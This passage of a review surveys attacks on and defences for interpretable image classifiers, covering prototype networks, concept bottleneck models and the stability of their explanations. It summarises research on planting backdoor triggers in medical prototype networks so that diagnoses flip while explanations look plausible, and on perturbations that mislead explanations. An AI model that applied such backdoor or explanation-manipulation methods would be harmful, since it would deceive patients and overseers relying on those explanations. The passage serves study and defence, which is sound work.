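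Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, designed an attack that exploits this gap. They trained two networks on MNIST and looked for small changes to an image that would change the concepts but not the predicted digit. They used projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps along the gradient and moves the image back whenever it leaves the perturbation set. Each pixel could change by at most 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is 30% of the range, so the changes may be visible.

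One target was a self-explaining network with 12 concepts, trained with Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's own code. The attack starts with an image *x*, such as a 9, and a target image *x*ₜ of another digit, such as a 2. It then searches for a changed image *x*\* that minimises

‖*h*(*x*\*) − *h*(*x*ₜ)‖ + λ · (classification loss for the original label)

The first term pulls the concepts towards those of the 2, and the second penalizes any change of label. In Zheng and colleagues' example, the changed 9 still looked like a 9, but its concepts were close to those of the 2. The relevance scores hardly moved, which surprised the researchers, who had expected the scores to change as if the image were a 2. A successful attack could therefore have an excellent stability score, because the numerator stays small while the denominator grows.

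Normally, an image's concepts are much closer to those of the nearest image of the same digit than to those of any other digit. When the attack was repeated across the test set, the distance to an image of a different digit was typically smaller than the normal distance to the nearest image of the same digit. The comparison favoured the network, because each attack tried only 100 random targets, while the normal distances came from searching the whole test set.

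The other target was PrototypeDL, an early prototype network that encodes an image as a vector and uses the vector's distances to 15 prototypes as its concepts. The attack increased the average distance to prototypes of the correct digit and reduced the average distance to the others, with penalties for changing the label and for making the distances large overall. The table lists the nearest prototype for the five images that Zheng and colleagues show.

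| Image | Nearest prototype before the attack | Nearest prototype after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | a 2, at 0.23 | a 0, at 0.94 |
| 3 | a 3, at 0.28 | a 2, at 0.58 |
| 8 | an 8, at 0.47 | a 0, at 0.76 |
| 5 | a 5, at 0.14 | a 0, at 0.51 |
| 7 | a 7, at 0.35 | a 7, at 0.95 |

The attack on the 7 only weakened the resemblance, but the other four images ended up closest to a prototype of the wrong digit. Before the attack, nearly all test images were closer to prototypes of the correct digit than to those of any other digit. Afterward, the two sets of distances had almost the same distribution. Zheng and colleagues plot these distributions for both networks but give no success rate, so it is unclear how often a user would see a misleading explanation.

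PrototypeDL applies the same final weights to every image, so its local Lipschitz estimate is exactly zero. This is the true maximum, so a better search would not find a larger value. The explanations stayed faithful in the narrow sense that the final layer used the new distances. But the natural reading, that the network classified the image as a 2 because the image most resembled a prototype of a 2, was wrong.

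Zheng and colleagues suggest training the concept encoder on attacked images, or limiting how fast *h* can change with *x*. Any bound on the whole explanation has to account for this encoder.

A score can also cover all the numbers in an explanation but measure the wrong kind of change. In *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, Chen, Guo and colleagues argue that the usual distances between explanations do not match human perception, and they measure the stability of the top *k* features instead. For example, if the second- and third-largest contributions to a loan refusal are +0.50 and +0.49, moving the explanation by a distance of 0.014 can swap them, and a refusal letter that lists the top two reasons would then give a different second reason.

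### Stable but uninformative explanations

A lender could achieve perfect stability by listing debt and credit history in every refusal letter. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) noted that a "vacuous constant explanation" has the lowest possible *max-sensitivity*, which is the largest change in the explanation within a given distance of the input. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) makes the same point about explanations that consist of a set of features.

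An additive model offers some protection against giving every applicant the same explanation, because its contributions add up to the prediction. If the contributions were the same for every applicant, the prediction would be too. This protection disappears when the user sees only the names of the largest contributions, or when the stability score covers only the relevance scores, as it does for PrototypeDL.

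Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *Meta-evaluating stability measures*, tested whether max-sensitivity and its average version can at least recognise random explanations. They replaced the explanations with Gaussian noise and expected a score of 1.0, but the measures gave 0.011 and 0.010, where 0 means perfect stability. They blame how the measures select neighbours. The fault is more likely in how the software selected or scaled the comparisons than in the formula itself, since even two single random numbers from their noise distribution differ by 1.13 on average.

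Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested a decision tree with 64,337 nodes, whose explanations they could read directly from the path. Both stability measures gave exactly 0, which they consider the correct score for a perfect explanation. But a tree's correct explanation can change when an input crosses a threshold, so a score of 0 means only that the sampled changes did not alter the explanation.

### When a faithful explanation has to change

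An explanation may also change because the model's behaviour changes. Suppose a second loan applicant has a total of +0.3 with 24 months of credit history, so the lender refuses the loan. At 25 months the credit-history curve drops by 0.6, the total becomes −0.3, and the lender approves it. An explanation that stayed the same would leave out the reason for the approval.

The lender could smooth the explanation by averaging the curve over three neighbouring months. If the curve is +0.7 up to 24 months and +0.1 from 25 months on, the smoothed values are +0.7 at 23 months, +0.5 at 24, +0.3 at 25 and +0.1 at 26. The largest monthly change falls from 0.6 to 0.2, so the explanation is three times as stable, but it is wrong at 24 and 25 months, where the model still adds +0.7 and +0.1. Using the smoothed curve for predictions as well would make the explanation faithful again, but it would also create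 a different model that may make different decisions.

In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) proved that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad, which also works by averaging. Their experiments with six explanation methods and four types of network supported the result.

Yeh and colleagues, however, found that modest smoothing can improve stability and faithfulness together. To measure faithfulness, they changed the input, used the explanation to predict the change in output, and called the average squared error *infidelity*. On MNIST, SmoothGrad reduced the max-sensitivity of gradient explanations from 0.86 to 0.23 and their infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. The two findings are compatible because the proof by Yeh and colleagues applies, roughly, when the explanation is much more erratic than the model, so that averaging mostly removes noise. In the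 additive loan model, the explanation is exactly as erratic as the curve that produces the prediction, so averaging removes real information.

Smoothing also did little to help people understand a model. Yeh and colleagues trained one model to rely on a picture and another to rely on its caption, then asked 16 people to use explanations to work out which one each model relied on. People were right 47% of the time with plain gradients and 50% with smoothed ones, no better than guessing. They were right 88% of the time with an explanation that had the lowest possible infidelity, although the researchers had tailored it to the choice between picture and caption.

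### Criteria for robust explanations

Philosophers of science often trust a result more when several independent methods support it. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, apply this idea to post-hoc explanations. They require a method to give similar explanations for similar input-output pairs and distinct explanations for distinct pairs, with some exceptions allowed. They also require different methods with the same explanatory goal to agree with each other.

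A constant explanation fails the requirement of distinctness. So do most saliency maps in an earlier experiment that Schuster and Boge discuss, because they looked strikingly similar for trained networks and for networks with random weights. In the case of the second loan applicant, the applications at 24 and 25 months are nearly identical, but one is refused and the other approved, so a suitable distance that compares outputs as well as inputs would treat them as different cases. A method that met only the similarity requirement could give both the same explanation and hide how sensitive the model is.

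Schuster and Boge acknowledge that consistency does not ensure correctness. Suppose a software error swaps the labels "debt" and "income" in every explanation. The criteria would not detect the error, because similar cases still get similar explanations, different cases still get different ones, and a second method that uses the same mislabelled data will agree. With an additive model, someone can find the error by recomputing the contributions. Such errors are harder to find when a neural network computes the concepts, because a concept's name may not match what the encoder detects.

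Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. They argue that robust explanations should help to uncover faithful ones, but still call reproducibility "necessary but not sufficient". They imagine a translation model with a neuron that makes the Spanish word for "the" masculine. If every doctor in the training data is male and every man is a doctor, "doctor" and "male" describe the neuron equally well, and both descriptions are perfectly stable. Only sentences that distinguish the two, such as one about a female doctor, can show which is right.

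### What a guarantee has to specify

Since a faithful explanation must sometimes change, a guarantee has to specify when the explanation should stay the same. For the first loan applicant, the lender could guarantee that the letter will list debt and credit history as long as the history is shorter than 25 months and everything else stays the same. This follows from the shape of the curve. The guarantee doesn't cover a history of 25 months, because the reasons should change there.

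Khan and colleagues' theorem on SHAP also holds only if the predictor is smooth. They estimated from samples how often this condition holds, so the resulting numbers for a particular network are estimates and can't serve as certificates.

Someone also has to justify the chosen conditions. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a faithfulness measure can be chosen based on what the explanation is meant to explain, the rules about what it must disclose, and the purpose of the disclosure. The same considerations can guide the choice of a stability guarantee. For a refusal letter, the lender needs to know that the list of reasons will stay the same. A bound on how much each contribution can change is enough if it is less than half the gap between the last reason on the list and the next one. For the first applicant, credit history contributes +0.7 and inquiries +0.3, so a proof that every contribution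 changes by less than 0.2 would guarantee that the letter lists the same two reasons.

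## Can a prototype network's explanation be manipulated?

A prototype network explains its predictions by the input's similarity to prototypes, but its encoder determines what counts as similar. An attack on PrototypeDL, which compares whole images, showed that a small change to an image can make a prototype of the wrong digit its closest match. ProtoPNet and its successors also mark where in the image the match occurs, which gives an attacker more of the explanation to manipulate. Researchers have moved matches to the wrong part of a bird, replaced prototype pictures with photographs of cars, and hidden the cause of a changed diagnosis.

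### Similarity in latent space

ProtoPNet measures the similarity between a patch and a prototype only by the distance between their vectors in *latent space*, the space of vectors that its encoder produces. Training pushes patches' vectors toward prototypes of their own class and away from those of other classes. Two patches can therefore be close together because both help to identify the same species, even if a person would not find them alike.

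An attacker also doesn't need to move a vector far. In the sparrow example, the similarities were 3.954 and 1.447. If the small constant *a* in ProtoPNet's similarity formula is 0.0001, the corresponding distances are 0.14 and 0.55, so making the weaker match as strong as the other means moving its vector about 0.42 towards the prototype. Changing every value in a 72 × 72 colour patch by 8/255, or about 3% of the range, is hard to see, but the 15,552 small changes add up to a Euclidean distance of 3.9. The attack works if the encoder converts about a ninth of that distance into movement towards the prototype. Because the network keeps only the highest similarity for each prototype, the marked location jumps as soon as another patch scores slightly higher.

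### Moving the match

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) ran the first test of this kind on ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* They argued that people can understand ProtoPNet's explanations only if the network and a person agree on which image patches are similar. Using CUB-200-2011, a standard dataset of photographs of 200 bird species, they tested whether the network scores patches as similar when a person would not, and whether it fails to do so when a person would.

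One experiment started with a photograph in which a prototype of a bird's head matched the bird's head. It then used projected gradient descent to find faint noise that raised the prototype's similarity to another place, such as the stomach, and lowered its similarity to the head. No pixel value could change by more than 8/255, and the noise covered only the relevant patches. In the main example, the head prototype matched the stomach even more strongly than it had matched the head, but the network still identified the species correctly.

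To find out how often this works, they tried to move the five strongest matches in each of 200 correctly classified images, and counted an image as a success if at least one match moved. They also tested *adversarial training*, a defence that adds attacked images to the training data.

| Encoder and training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy when attacked | Images with a moved match |
|---|---|---|---|
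| ResNet-18, standard | 75.8% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 56.3% | 15.8% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34, standard | 79.6% | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34, adversarial | 58.8% | 24.2% | 27.0% |

Adversarial training cut the attack's success rate by about two-thirds but lowered accuracy by roughly 20 percentage points. It was designed to prevent wrong labels, so a defence aimed at the similarities might offer a better balance between protection and accuracy. The counting rule also favours the attacker, since an attack counts as successful if it moves just one of five matches.

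The other experiment involved no attacker. Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression to the images of a randomly chosen half of the species, as might happen when a dataset combines several sources. They trained the network on this mixture, then compared its response to compressed and uncompressed copies of the same test image. To a person, the copies looked almost identical, but the similarity to the top prototype fell sharply without compression, and other prototypes often replaced it.

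Accuracy fell too, from 80–82% on the mixed test set to 45–50% when all the test images were uncompressed. Only half of the images differed between the two test sets, so accuracy on those images must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 points. The networks had evidently learned to use compression as a clue to the species, yet their explanations still pointed to parts of birds. When the researchers instead compressed training images at random, regardless of species, accuracy was 74–78% on both test sets. The similarities became much less erratic, but the problem did not disappear.

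### Car prototypes and hidden triggers

Baniecki and Biecek considered a more powerful attacker, who has full access to the data and the model and can retrain it. A dishonest supplier would have this access, unlike someone who can only submit images.

Baniecki and Biecek first attacked ProtoViT, a prototype network built on a vision transformer. Like ProtoPNet, it replaces each learned prototype with the vector of a real training patch. They trained ProtoViT to recognise birds, replaced its prototypes with the closest vectors from photographs of cars, and retrained the final layer. The most accurate version still identified 85.7% of the birds correctly, compared with 87.2% before the attack. The smallest version's accuracy fell further, from 84.5% to 77.8%. In one explanation, a bird's eye matched a car's headlight with a similarity of 3.23 out of a maximum of 4.

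Anyone who looked at these explanations would notice the cars, but the attack shows that high accuracy is poor evidence that a network's prototypes are meaningful. A subtler version used birds from 13 species outside the dataset, and the most accurate network kept 85.6% accuracy. A user who isn't an expert on birds could easily miss that substitution.

Baniecki and Biecek's other attack planted a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that changes the prediction whenever an image contains a particular mark, the trigger. They retrained versions of PIP-Net, another prototype network, that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant and bone X-rays as normal or abnormal. After retraining, a small mark in a corner of the image reversed the diagnosis. In the disguised form of the attack, training also kept the explanation close to the original. In the "red herring" form, the explanation could change to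 show convincing but false evidence for the new diagnosis.

With the most vulnerable encoder, the disguised attack reversed 91.0% of the skin-lesion predictions, while accuracy on normal images fell from 87.6% to 87.5%. The red herring reversed 97.3% with no loss of accuracy. Across all encoders and both tasks, success rates ranged from about 75% to 97%. The trigger increased the mismatch with the original explanations by a factor of only 1.3 in the disguised attack and 26 in the red herring.

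Inspecting the prototypes would not necessarily expose the backdoor, because the images used to illustrate them contain no triggers. However, some triggers, or triggers in one particular corner, failed to change the diagnosis, and the explanation then highlighted the trigger. PIP-Net is also designed to abstain when an image is unlike its training data, but Baniecki and Biecek could not reproduce this behaviour. Their medical models accepted about 65% of bird photographs as similar to the training data.

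Baniecki and Biecek did not attack concept bottleneck models, but they argue that these models would resist prototype replacement because people label the concepts in advance and no step attaches pictures to learned vectors. They also expect backdoors to be easier to spot, since a user can compare a named concept with the image. PIP-Net also resists prototype replacement because it lacks that step, but it was still vulnerable to backdoors. Baniecki and Biecek knew of no work on backdoors in concept bottleneck models and recommended that researchers test them.

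### Part consistency and part stability

These attacks show how explanations can fail, but comparing networks requires a common measure. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) proposed two scores that use the bird dataset's labels for 15 body parts, such as the eye, breast and leg.

For each prototype *j* and image *x*, they draw a box of 72 × 72 pixels around the point of highest similarity. The list *o*ⱼ(*x*) has a 1 for every labelled part inside the box and a 0 for every part outside it. Averaging these lists over all test images of the prototype's own species gives *a*ⱼ, which records how often each part appears in the box. With *M* prototypes, the scores are

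part consistency = (1/*M*) Σⱼ 1[max *a*ⱼ ≥ 0.8]

part stability = (1/*M*) Σⱼ (share of test images with *o*ⱼ(*x*) = *o*ⱼ(*x* + ξ))

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and ξ is noise. Part consistency is thus the share of prototypes that find the same body part in at least 80% of images. If a species has 30 test images and a prototype's box contains the beak in 25 of them, the prototype passes. If the box contains the beak in only 23 and no other part more often, it fails. Despite the name, this score compares images within one trained network and does not compare training runs.

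Part stability counts a slight shift as a complete change if it brings the forehead into a box with the beak and eye. But it counts a prototype as stable if it matches empty background both before and after the noise, because both lists contain only zeros. That prototype would fail the part consistency test, so it makes sense to report the two scores together.

The original ProtoPNet scored poorly. Its part consistency ranged from 15.1% to 31.6% across five encoders, so most of its prototypes did not stand for a single body part. Its part stability under random noise was between 53.8% and 60.4%. Huang and colleagues also tested adversarial noise and reported that the results agreed with those for random noise.

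They found that more accurate prototype networks generally had higher scores, and argued that a network that compares a head with a stomach will make mistakes. The car prototypes show that this pattern does not always hold, since accuracy stayed high after the pictures lost their meaning. *OPAL* (2026), which introduces a newer prototype network, also found that removing two of its components left accuracy almost unchanged but markedly lowered both part scores.

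### Changes outside the marked region

The box drawn on an image can be misleading even if it stays in place. A user naturally assumes that the pixels inside the box produced the match. However, each vector in the encoder's last layer can depend on a much larger area, including the background. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, call this problem *spatial misalignment*. They define it as the largest change in a prototype's similarity map that someone can cause by altering only pixels outside the marked region:

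Δ = max ‖*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x̄*)‖

Here *s* is the map of similarities across the image, and *x̄* is any version of *x* that is unchanged inside the region. If Δ is zero, the pixels outside the region have no effect on the explanation.

The benchmark takes the strongest prototype in each test image and uses projected gradient descent to weaken its match from outside the box. Like any search, it can reveal misalignment but cannot rule it out. Sacha and colleagues then calculate three measures:

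- *Location change* is 1 − |*b* ∩ *b̄*|/|*b* ∪ *b̄*|, where *b* and *b̄* are the boxes before and after the attack. If two boxes of equal size share half their area, it is 67%.
- *Activation change* is (*g* − *ḡ*)/*g*, where *g* and *ḡ* are the prototype's highest similarity before and after. A fall from 4 to 1 gives 75%.
- *Rank change* is the increase in the number of prototypes from other classes that score higher than the original one.

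The benchmark averages each measure over the test images, and lower values are better. Sacha and colleagues also propose two ways to reduce misalignment during training. One covers random rectangles of the training images with noise or grey. The other passes each image through the network a second time with everything outside the marked region hidden, and penalises any change in the similarity map. The table shows each original network, its best variant, and the part scores that Huang and colleagues measured on separately trained networks.

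| Network | Part consistency | Part stability | Location change, before → after | Activation change, before → after | Rank change, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 15.1% | 53.8% | 24.0% → 8.5% | 23.7% → 1.7% | 13.5 → 1.6 |
| TesNet | 53.3% | 65.4% | 16.0% → 9.0% | 3.4% → 0.1% | 2.9 → 0.4 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4% | 57.6% | 31.8% → 30.0% | 11.2% → 8.4% | 4.5 → 4.1 |
| ProtoTree | 10.0% | 21.6% | 27.7% → 20.7% | 6.5% → 1.7% | 12.7 → 6.2 |

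A network that does well on one measure can do worse on another. ProtoPool has better part scores than ProtoPNet, but its boxes move further when the background changes. TesNet does best on every measure before the extra training. Sacha and colleagues suspect this is because TesNet projects patch vectors onto prototypes instead of measuring the distance between them. Removing TesNet's special training terms made little difference.

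ProtoPNet's accuracy on clean images was 76.4% before the improvements and 76.5% after, and its accuracy on attacked images rose from 68.2% to 74.0%. Hoffmann and colleagues, by contrast, saw a large drop in accuracy. The second pass added about 40% to training time. But the two defences faced different attacks. Sacha and colleagues leave the marked region untouched, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues add noise to both the matching patch and the place where they want the match to move. A network could therefore do well on the misalignment benchmark and still match a head prototype to a stomach.

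### Prototype networks for text

Some researchers have argued that prototypes make the predictions themselves more robust, because the classifier compares an input with typical examples of each class. Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Robust Text Classification* by adding prototype layers to three language models and applying five attacks that replace words or alter characters while trying to preserve the meaning.

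Attacks that targeted each model directly succeeded less often against the prototype version in every combination of model, dataset and attack. On film reviews, one attack fooled the ordinary BERT model 82.5% of the time and the prototype version 42.8% of the time. These comparisons favor the prototype versions because they use the prototype settings that gave the greatest robustness. When the attacks used texts prepared in advance against other models, the prototype versions did better in 93.7% of conditions at their best settings, but in only 31.2% when averaged over all settings. Very few prototypes, or very tight clustering around them, made the models more vulnerable. Adversarial training of the ordinary models gave better results than prototypes in 71.2% of conditions, though it required extra data.

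These figures concern predictions, but some of the examples include the explanations. In one, an attack turned a Welsh saint into a "street", and the two most important prototypes changed from ones associated with people to ones associated with places, which correctly reflected the new, mistaken prediction. In another, the attack described a professor as a poet and scholar. The prediction stayed the same, but the second prototype changed from one associated with people to one associated with creative works. An explanation can therefore be less robust than the prediction it accompanies. Sourati and colleagues attribute the correct prediction to unchanged prototypes, although their own table shows this change.

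### Defences and newer networks

Researchers disagree about how much these failures undermine prototype networks. Baniecki and Biecek call them "at most explainable, but uninterpretable" and think they guarantee correctness no better than black-box models do. Hoffmann and colleagues describe their work as a call for caution and do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful, a point that *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) repeats. The disagreement depends partly on which threat is considered. Someone who trusts the supplier has less reason to worry about car prototypes, but ordinary compression can still distort the explanations.

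Huang and colleagues redesigned ProtoPNet in response. An encoder's early layers preserve the positions of objects better than its late layers, so they trained the late layers to reproduce the early layers' pattern of similarities between places. They also made each prototype count only towards its own class. With the ResNet-34 encoder, the redesigned network reached 70.6% part consistency, 72.1% part stability and 84.0% accuracy. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) takes its prototypes from an already trained network and reports further gains over earlier designs, so high part scores do not depend on building prototypes in from the start.

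More recent networks still have weaknesses. *OPAL* reached 50.5% for part consistency and 75.9% for part stability, the second-best result on each in its comparison, so noise still changed the parts in about a quarter of cases. *ProtoQuant* (2026) did well on activation and rank change but only about as well as other networks on location change. The paper attributes this to inaccurate methods for drawing the marked region. Even if that is correct, the user still sees the inaccurate region. The part scores require labelled body parts, which few datasets have. *Tell me why* (2025) adapted these scores to FunnyBirds, a synthetic dataset with precise part labels.

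Adversarial training has had some success beyond photographs. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) attacked a prototype network for audio by pushing recordings towards randomly chosen prototypes. A score for the stability of the network's predictions and internal vectors fell below 0.49 under ordinary training once the perturbation size reached 0.05. With the better of two kinds of adversarial training, the score was still 0.57 at a size of 0.2. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) tested a model that detects phishing websites and found that attacks that preserved the label changed the model's explanations less than they changed LIME's, although LIME is a weak standard of comparison because it is itself unstable.

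Another defence limits how far a change to the input can move its latent vector. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) studies networks that choose the class of the nearest prototype. Let *D*⁺ be the distance from the latent vector to the nearest prototype of the correct class, and *D*⁻ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. The prediction cannot change until the vector has moved by more than (*D*⁻ − *D*⁺)/2. If the encoder stretches distances by at most a factor *L*, the input can therefore move by up to (*D*⁻ − *D*⁺)/(2*L*) without changing the prediction. For example, if *D*⁺ = 0.4, *D*⁻ = 1.0 and *L* = 10, the input can move by 0.03. The networks had one prototype per class, so as long as the prediction stays the same, the nearest prototype does too.

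On MNIST, this approach kept about 52.9% accuracy under an attack that cut the accuracy of networks without the limit to almost zero. But the training only penalises excessive stretching between an image and randomly chosen noisy copies, so the true value of *L* may be higher than the target. The calculated safe distance is therefore an estimate, not a certificate.

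## Do concept scores hold up under small changes to the input?

A concept bottleneck model predicts the class from its concept scores alone, and those scores are the explanation. After making a small change to an image, a developer can therefore check whether the concept scores changed and whether the class changed, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Class stays the same | Class changes |
|---|---|---|
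| **Concept scores stay the same** | The model is robust to this change | Impossible, since the class depends only on the scores |
| **Concept scores change** | The same decision now has a different explanation | The decision and its explanation change together |

A small change to the input can change the predicted class without changing the concepts shown to the user, unless the concept scores stay exactly the same. Users often see each concept listed as present or absent, with a cutoff at 0.5. Suppose a model predicts a species whenever three concept scores add up to more than 2. If all three fall from 0.9 to 0.6, the total drops from 2.7 to 1.8 and the class changes, but the user still sees all three concepts listed as present.

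The bottom-left outcome matters most here because anyone who monitors only the decisions will miss it. *Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning* (2025) describes such an attack on models that use attributes to recognise classes absent from their training data. The attack doesn't change the predicted class, so it doesn't cause the fall in class accuracy that might trigger a security warning.

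### Changing the concepts but not the class

Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, designed three attacks that change the concepts a model detects without changing its predicted class. Each searches for the image change that alters the concepts most, with a limit on how much any pixel can change. *Erasure* removes a concept the model had detected, *introduction* adds concepts it had not, and *confounding* does both. In one example, an attack raised the bone-spur score of a knee X-ray to a very high value without changing the severity grade. Sinha and colleagues warn that a doctor might respond with expensive drugs or even surgery.

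The attacks were tested on handwritten digits, CUB bird photographs and knee X-rays, excluding images that the model already misclassified. The models were trained in three ways. *Joint* training learns the concepts and the class together, *sequential* training learns the concepts first and then keeps them fixed, and *hybrid* training learns the concepts first and then trains the whole model. The table shows how often erasure succeeded.

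| Training | Digits | Birds | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Hybrid | 51% | 59% | 54% |
| Joint, with defence | 22% | 32% | 5% |
| Hybrid, with defence | 18% | 23% | 1% |

An attack that did not target the concept scores erased at most 4% of concepts, so a standard robustness test would have missed most of this weakness. The digit models had a separate concept for each digit, such as "is a 4", so a successful erasure could remove that concept from the explanation while the model still classified the image as a 4. On bird images, confounding an undefended joint model left 31% of the original concepts and added new ones equal to 13% of the original number.

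Sinha and colleagues expected joint training to be the most vulnerable, because it lets concepts pick up accidental correlations with the class. The erasure results fit this expectation, but confounding changed the knee X-ray scores by an average of 1.06 after sequential training and 0.57 after joint training.

The size of the attacks is hard to judge because the limits on pixel changes (0.2 for birds, 30 for digits and 10 for X-rays) evidently use different scales. If bird pixels run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.2 is a fifth of the range and may be visible. Doubling that limit raised the erasure rate on birds from 65% to 99%.

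The defence is adversarial training on images altered to maximise the error in the concept predictions rather than the class prediction. Bird classification error rose from 19% to 27% with joint training, and bird concept error from 13% to 19%. On knee X-rays, grading error rose from 0.38 to 0.44, but concept error fell slightly.

Doubling the limit on pixel changes to X-rays left the attack success rate against the defended hybrid model at 1%. This is encouraging, but failing to find more successful attacks does not prove that none exist.

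Baniecki and Biecek expected concept bottleneck models to resist prototype replacement, an attack that tampers with the model. These results do not contradict that expectation, because Sinha and colleagues' attacker only alters the image. Baniecki and Biecek also suggest that an attacker might target the automatic tools that some newer models use to generate and label concepts.

### Are interpretable models more robust?

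Other researchers have found that concept models resist attacks better than ordinary networks. Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025), in *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, studied models that rate film music for eight emotional qualities, such as tension and tenderness. Their concept model first predicts seven musical properties, including melodiousness and dissonance, then uses a linear layer to turn these into the eight ratings. They compared it with an ordinary network and with a control with the same layers as the concept model but no training on the musical properties. They trained each model ten times from different starting points.

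The attack slightly changed the spectrogram, the picture of the sound that the network receives, to push the ratings as far as possible from the correct values. Before the attack, the models had similar average errors of 0.10 to 0.11, although the concept model's ratings correlated less well with the correct ones (0.67, against 0.73 for the ordinary network). The attack increased the concept model's error much less than either black-box model's, and about as little as it increased the error of adversarially trained networks.

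The control makes it unlikely that the extra layer alone explains the result. But the concept model also learned from 5,000 music clips labelled with the musical properties, while the black-box models learned only from a collection of 360 film excerpts. The additional data may have helped as much as the concepts did. The differences were highly significant in t-tests with 359 degrees of freedom, which suggests that Hoedt and colleagues counted each of 36 test excerpts in each of ten runs as a separate observation. Those observations are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than the test results indicate. Hoedt and colleagues also stress that they studied only one model and one task.

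They also attacked and measured only the emotion ratings. The final layer turns seven properties into eight ratings, so a large change in the properties would usually show up in at least one rating. Stable ratings are therefore some evidence of stable concepts in this model, but an attack aimed at the concepts would test this more directly.

Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, reached a similar conclusion about images, again measuring only the predicted class. With pixel changes of up to 0.005 on the bird photographs, a sequentially trained concept model was 10.7 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary network with the same layers. However, the ordinary network was more accurate at limits of 0.0005 to 0.001, and it also did about 9% better after both kinds of model had received adversarial training.

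Rasheed and colleagues argue that concepts filter out irrelevant variation, so the output should respond less to small changes in the input. Their derivation assumes this filtering without proving it. The ordinary network has the same layers, and there is no mathematical reason its output must change faster.

The predicted class can also be robust because the second step of the model tolerates large changes in the concept scores. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, trained a model on 15 bird species to increase the smallest change in concept scores that would alter the class. The reported average rose from 0.46 to over 4,200, while accuracy fell by 2.2%. The second figure cannot be a real distance between sets of concept scores, because the model has 312 scores between 0 and 1, and no two sets can be more than √312, or about 17.7, apart. A model that still distinguishes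 15 species must change its answer somewhere within that distance. Even if the defence worked as intended, it would protect only the class, and the concept scores could change more before the class did.

### Different changes, measured in different places

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, trace the disagreement to what researchers change and where they measure the effect. Rasheed and colleagues measured the effect on the class, whereas Sinha and colleagues measured it on the concepts. Zhang and colleagues used generated images to compare an ordinary ResNet-50 with a concept model built on the same network. They could control the image generator by adding noise to its *latent code*, the list of numbers from which it makes an image, or by switching named attributes on or off.

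On generated bird images, the concept model's predictions changed slightly more often than the ordinary network's at every setting. With the faintest noise, 31.4% of the concept model's predictions changed, compared with 27.1% of the ordinary network's. Only one of the nine differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. On RIVAL-10, a dataset with ten easily distinguished classes, both models' predictions hardly ever changed.

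Zhang and colleagues then made that task harder by adding ten similar classes. At a moderate noise level, the concept model changed 6.1% of its predictions, and the ordinary network changed 8.0%. When they replaced ResNet-50 with DenseNet-161, the concept model changed 10.0% and the ordinary network 6.7%. PixPNet, a prototype network, changed its predictions more often than ResNet in all four bird tests.

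Deliberate attacks gave mixed results. At the lower of two strengths, the concept model kept 37.5% of its predictions when the attack altered the latent code, compared with 29.5% for the ordinary network. When the attack altered the generator's attributes, the concept model kept 60.5%, compared with 72% for the ordinary network. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a concept bottleneck reduces some weaknesses and adds others.

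However, a changed prediction can be correct in these tests. If the generator redraws a bird with different wings, a faithful model should change its wing concept scores, and the bird may now look like another species. The attribute tests measure how sensitive a model is to a real change in the picture, while Sinha and colleagues tried to change the concept scores without visibly changing the picture.

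Zhang and colleagues also measured how far the concept scores moved. The average distance was 1.28 both for birds under the faintest noise, where 31.4% of predictions changed, and for RIVAL-10 under stronger noise, where none did. The two sets of scores may not be on the same scale, but the RIVAL-10 result shows that concept scores can move even when every predicted class stays the same.

All of the paper's certificates cover the predicted class, and none limits how far the concept scores can move. They come from randomized smoothing, which averages a model's output over random noise, and they hold with 95% confidence. On RIVAL-10, at the highest noise setting, the class was guaranteed to stay the same under about three switched attributes on average. On birds, the average was below 0.01, so almost no image had a guarantee against even one switch. The certificates apply to changes inside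 the generator and don't cover altered pixels in a real photograph.

Zhang and colleagues are right that the earlier studies measured different things, but this does not fully explain why their results conflict. Rasheed and colleagues measured only changes in the predicted class, and whether concept models were more robust still depended on the size of the attack and on adversarial training. The evidence supports an advantage for concept models under particular attacks and training methods, but not a general rule that interpretable models are more robust. The evidence is less favourable for the explanation itself. Sinha and colleagues changed roughly half or more of the targeted concepts in most undefended models without changing the predicted class, and the studies that favour concept models did not attack the concept scores.

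### Concepts that depend on the wrong part of the image

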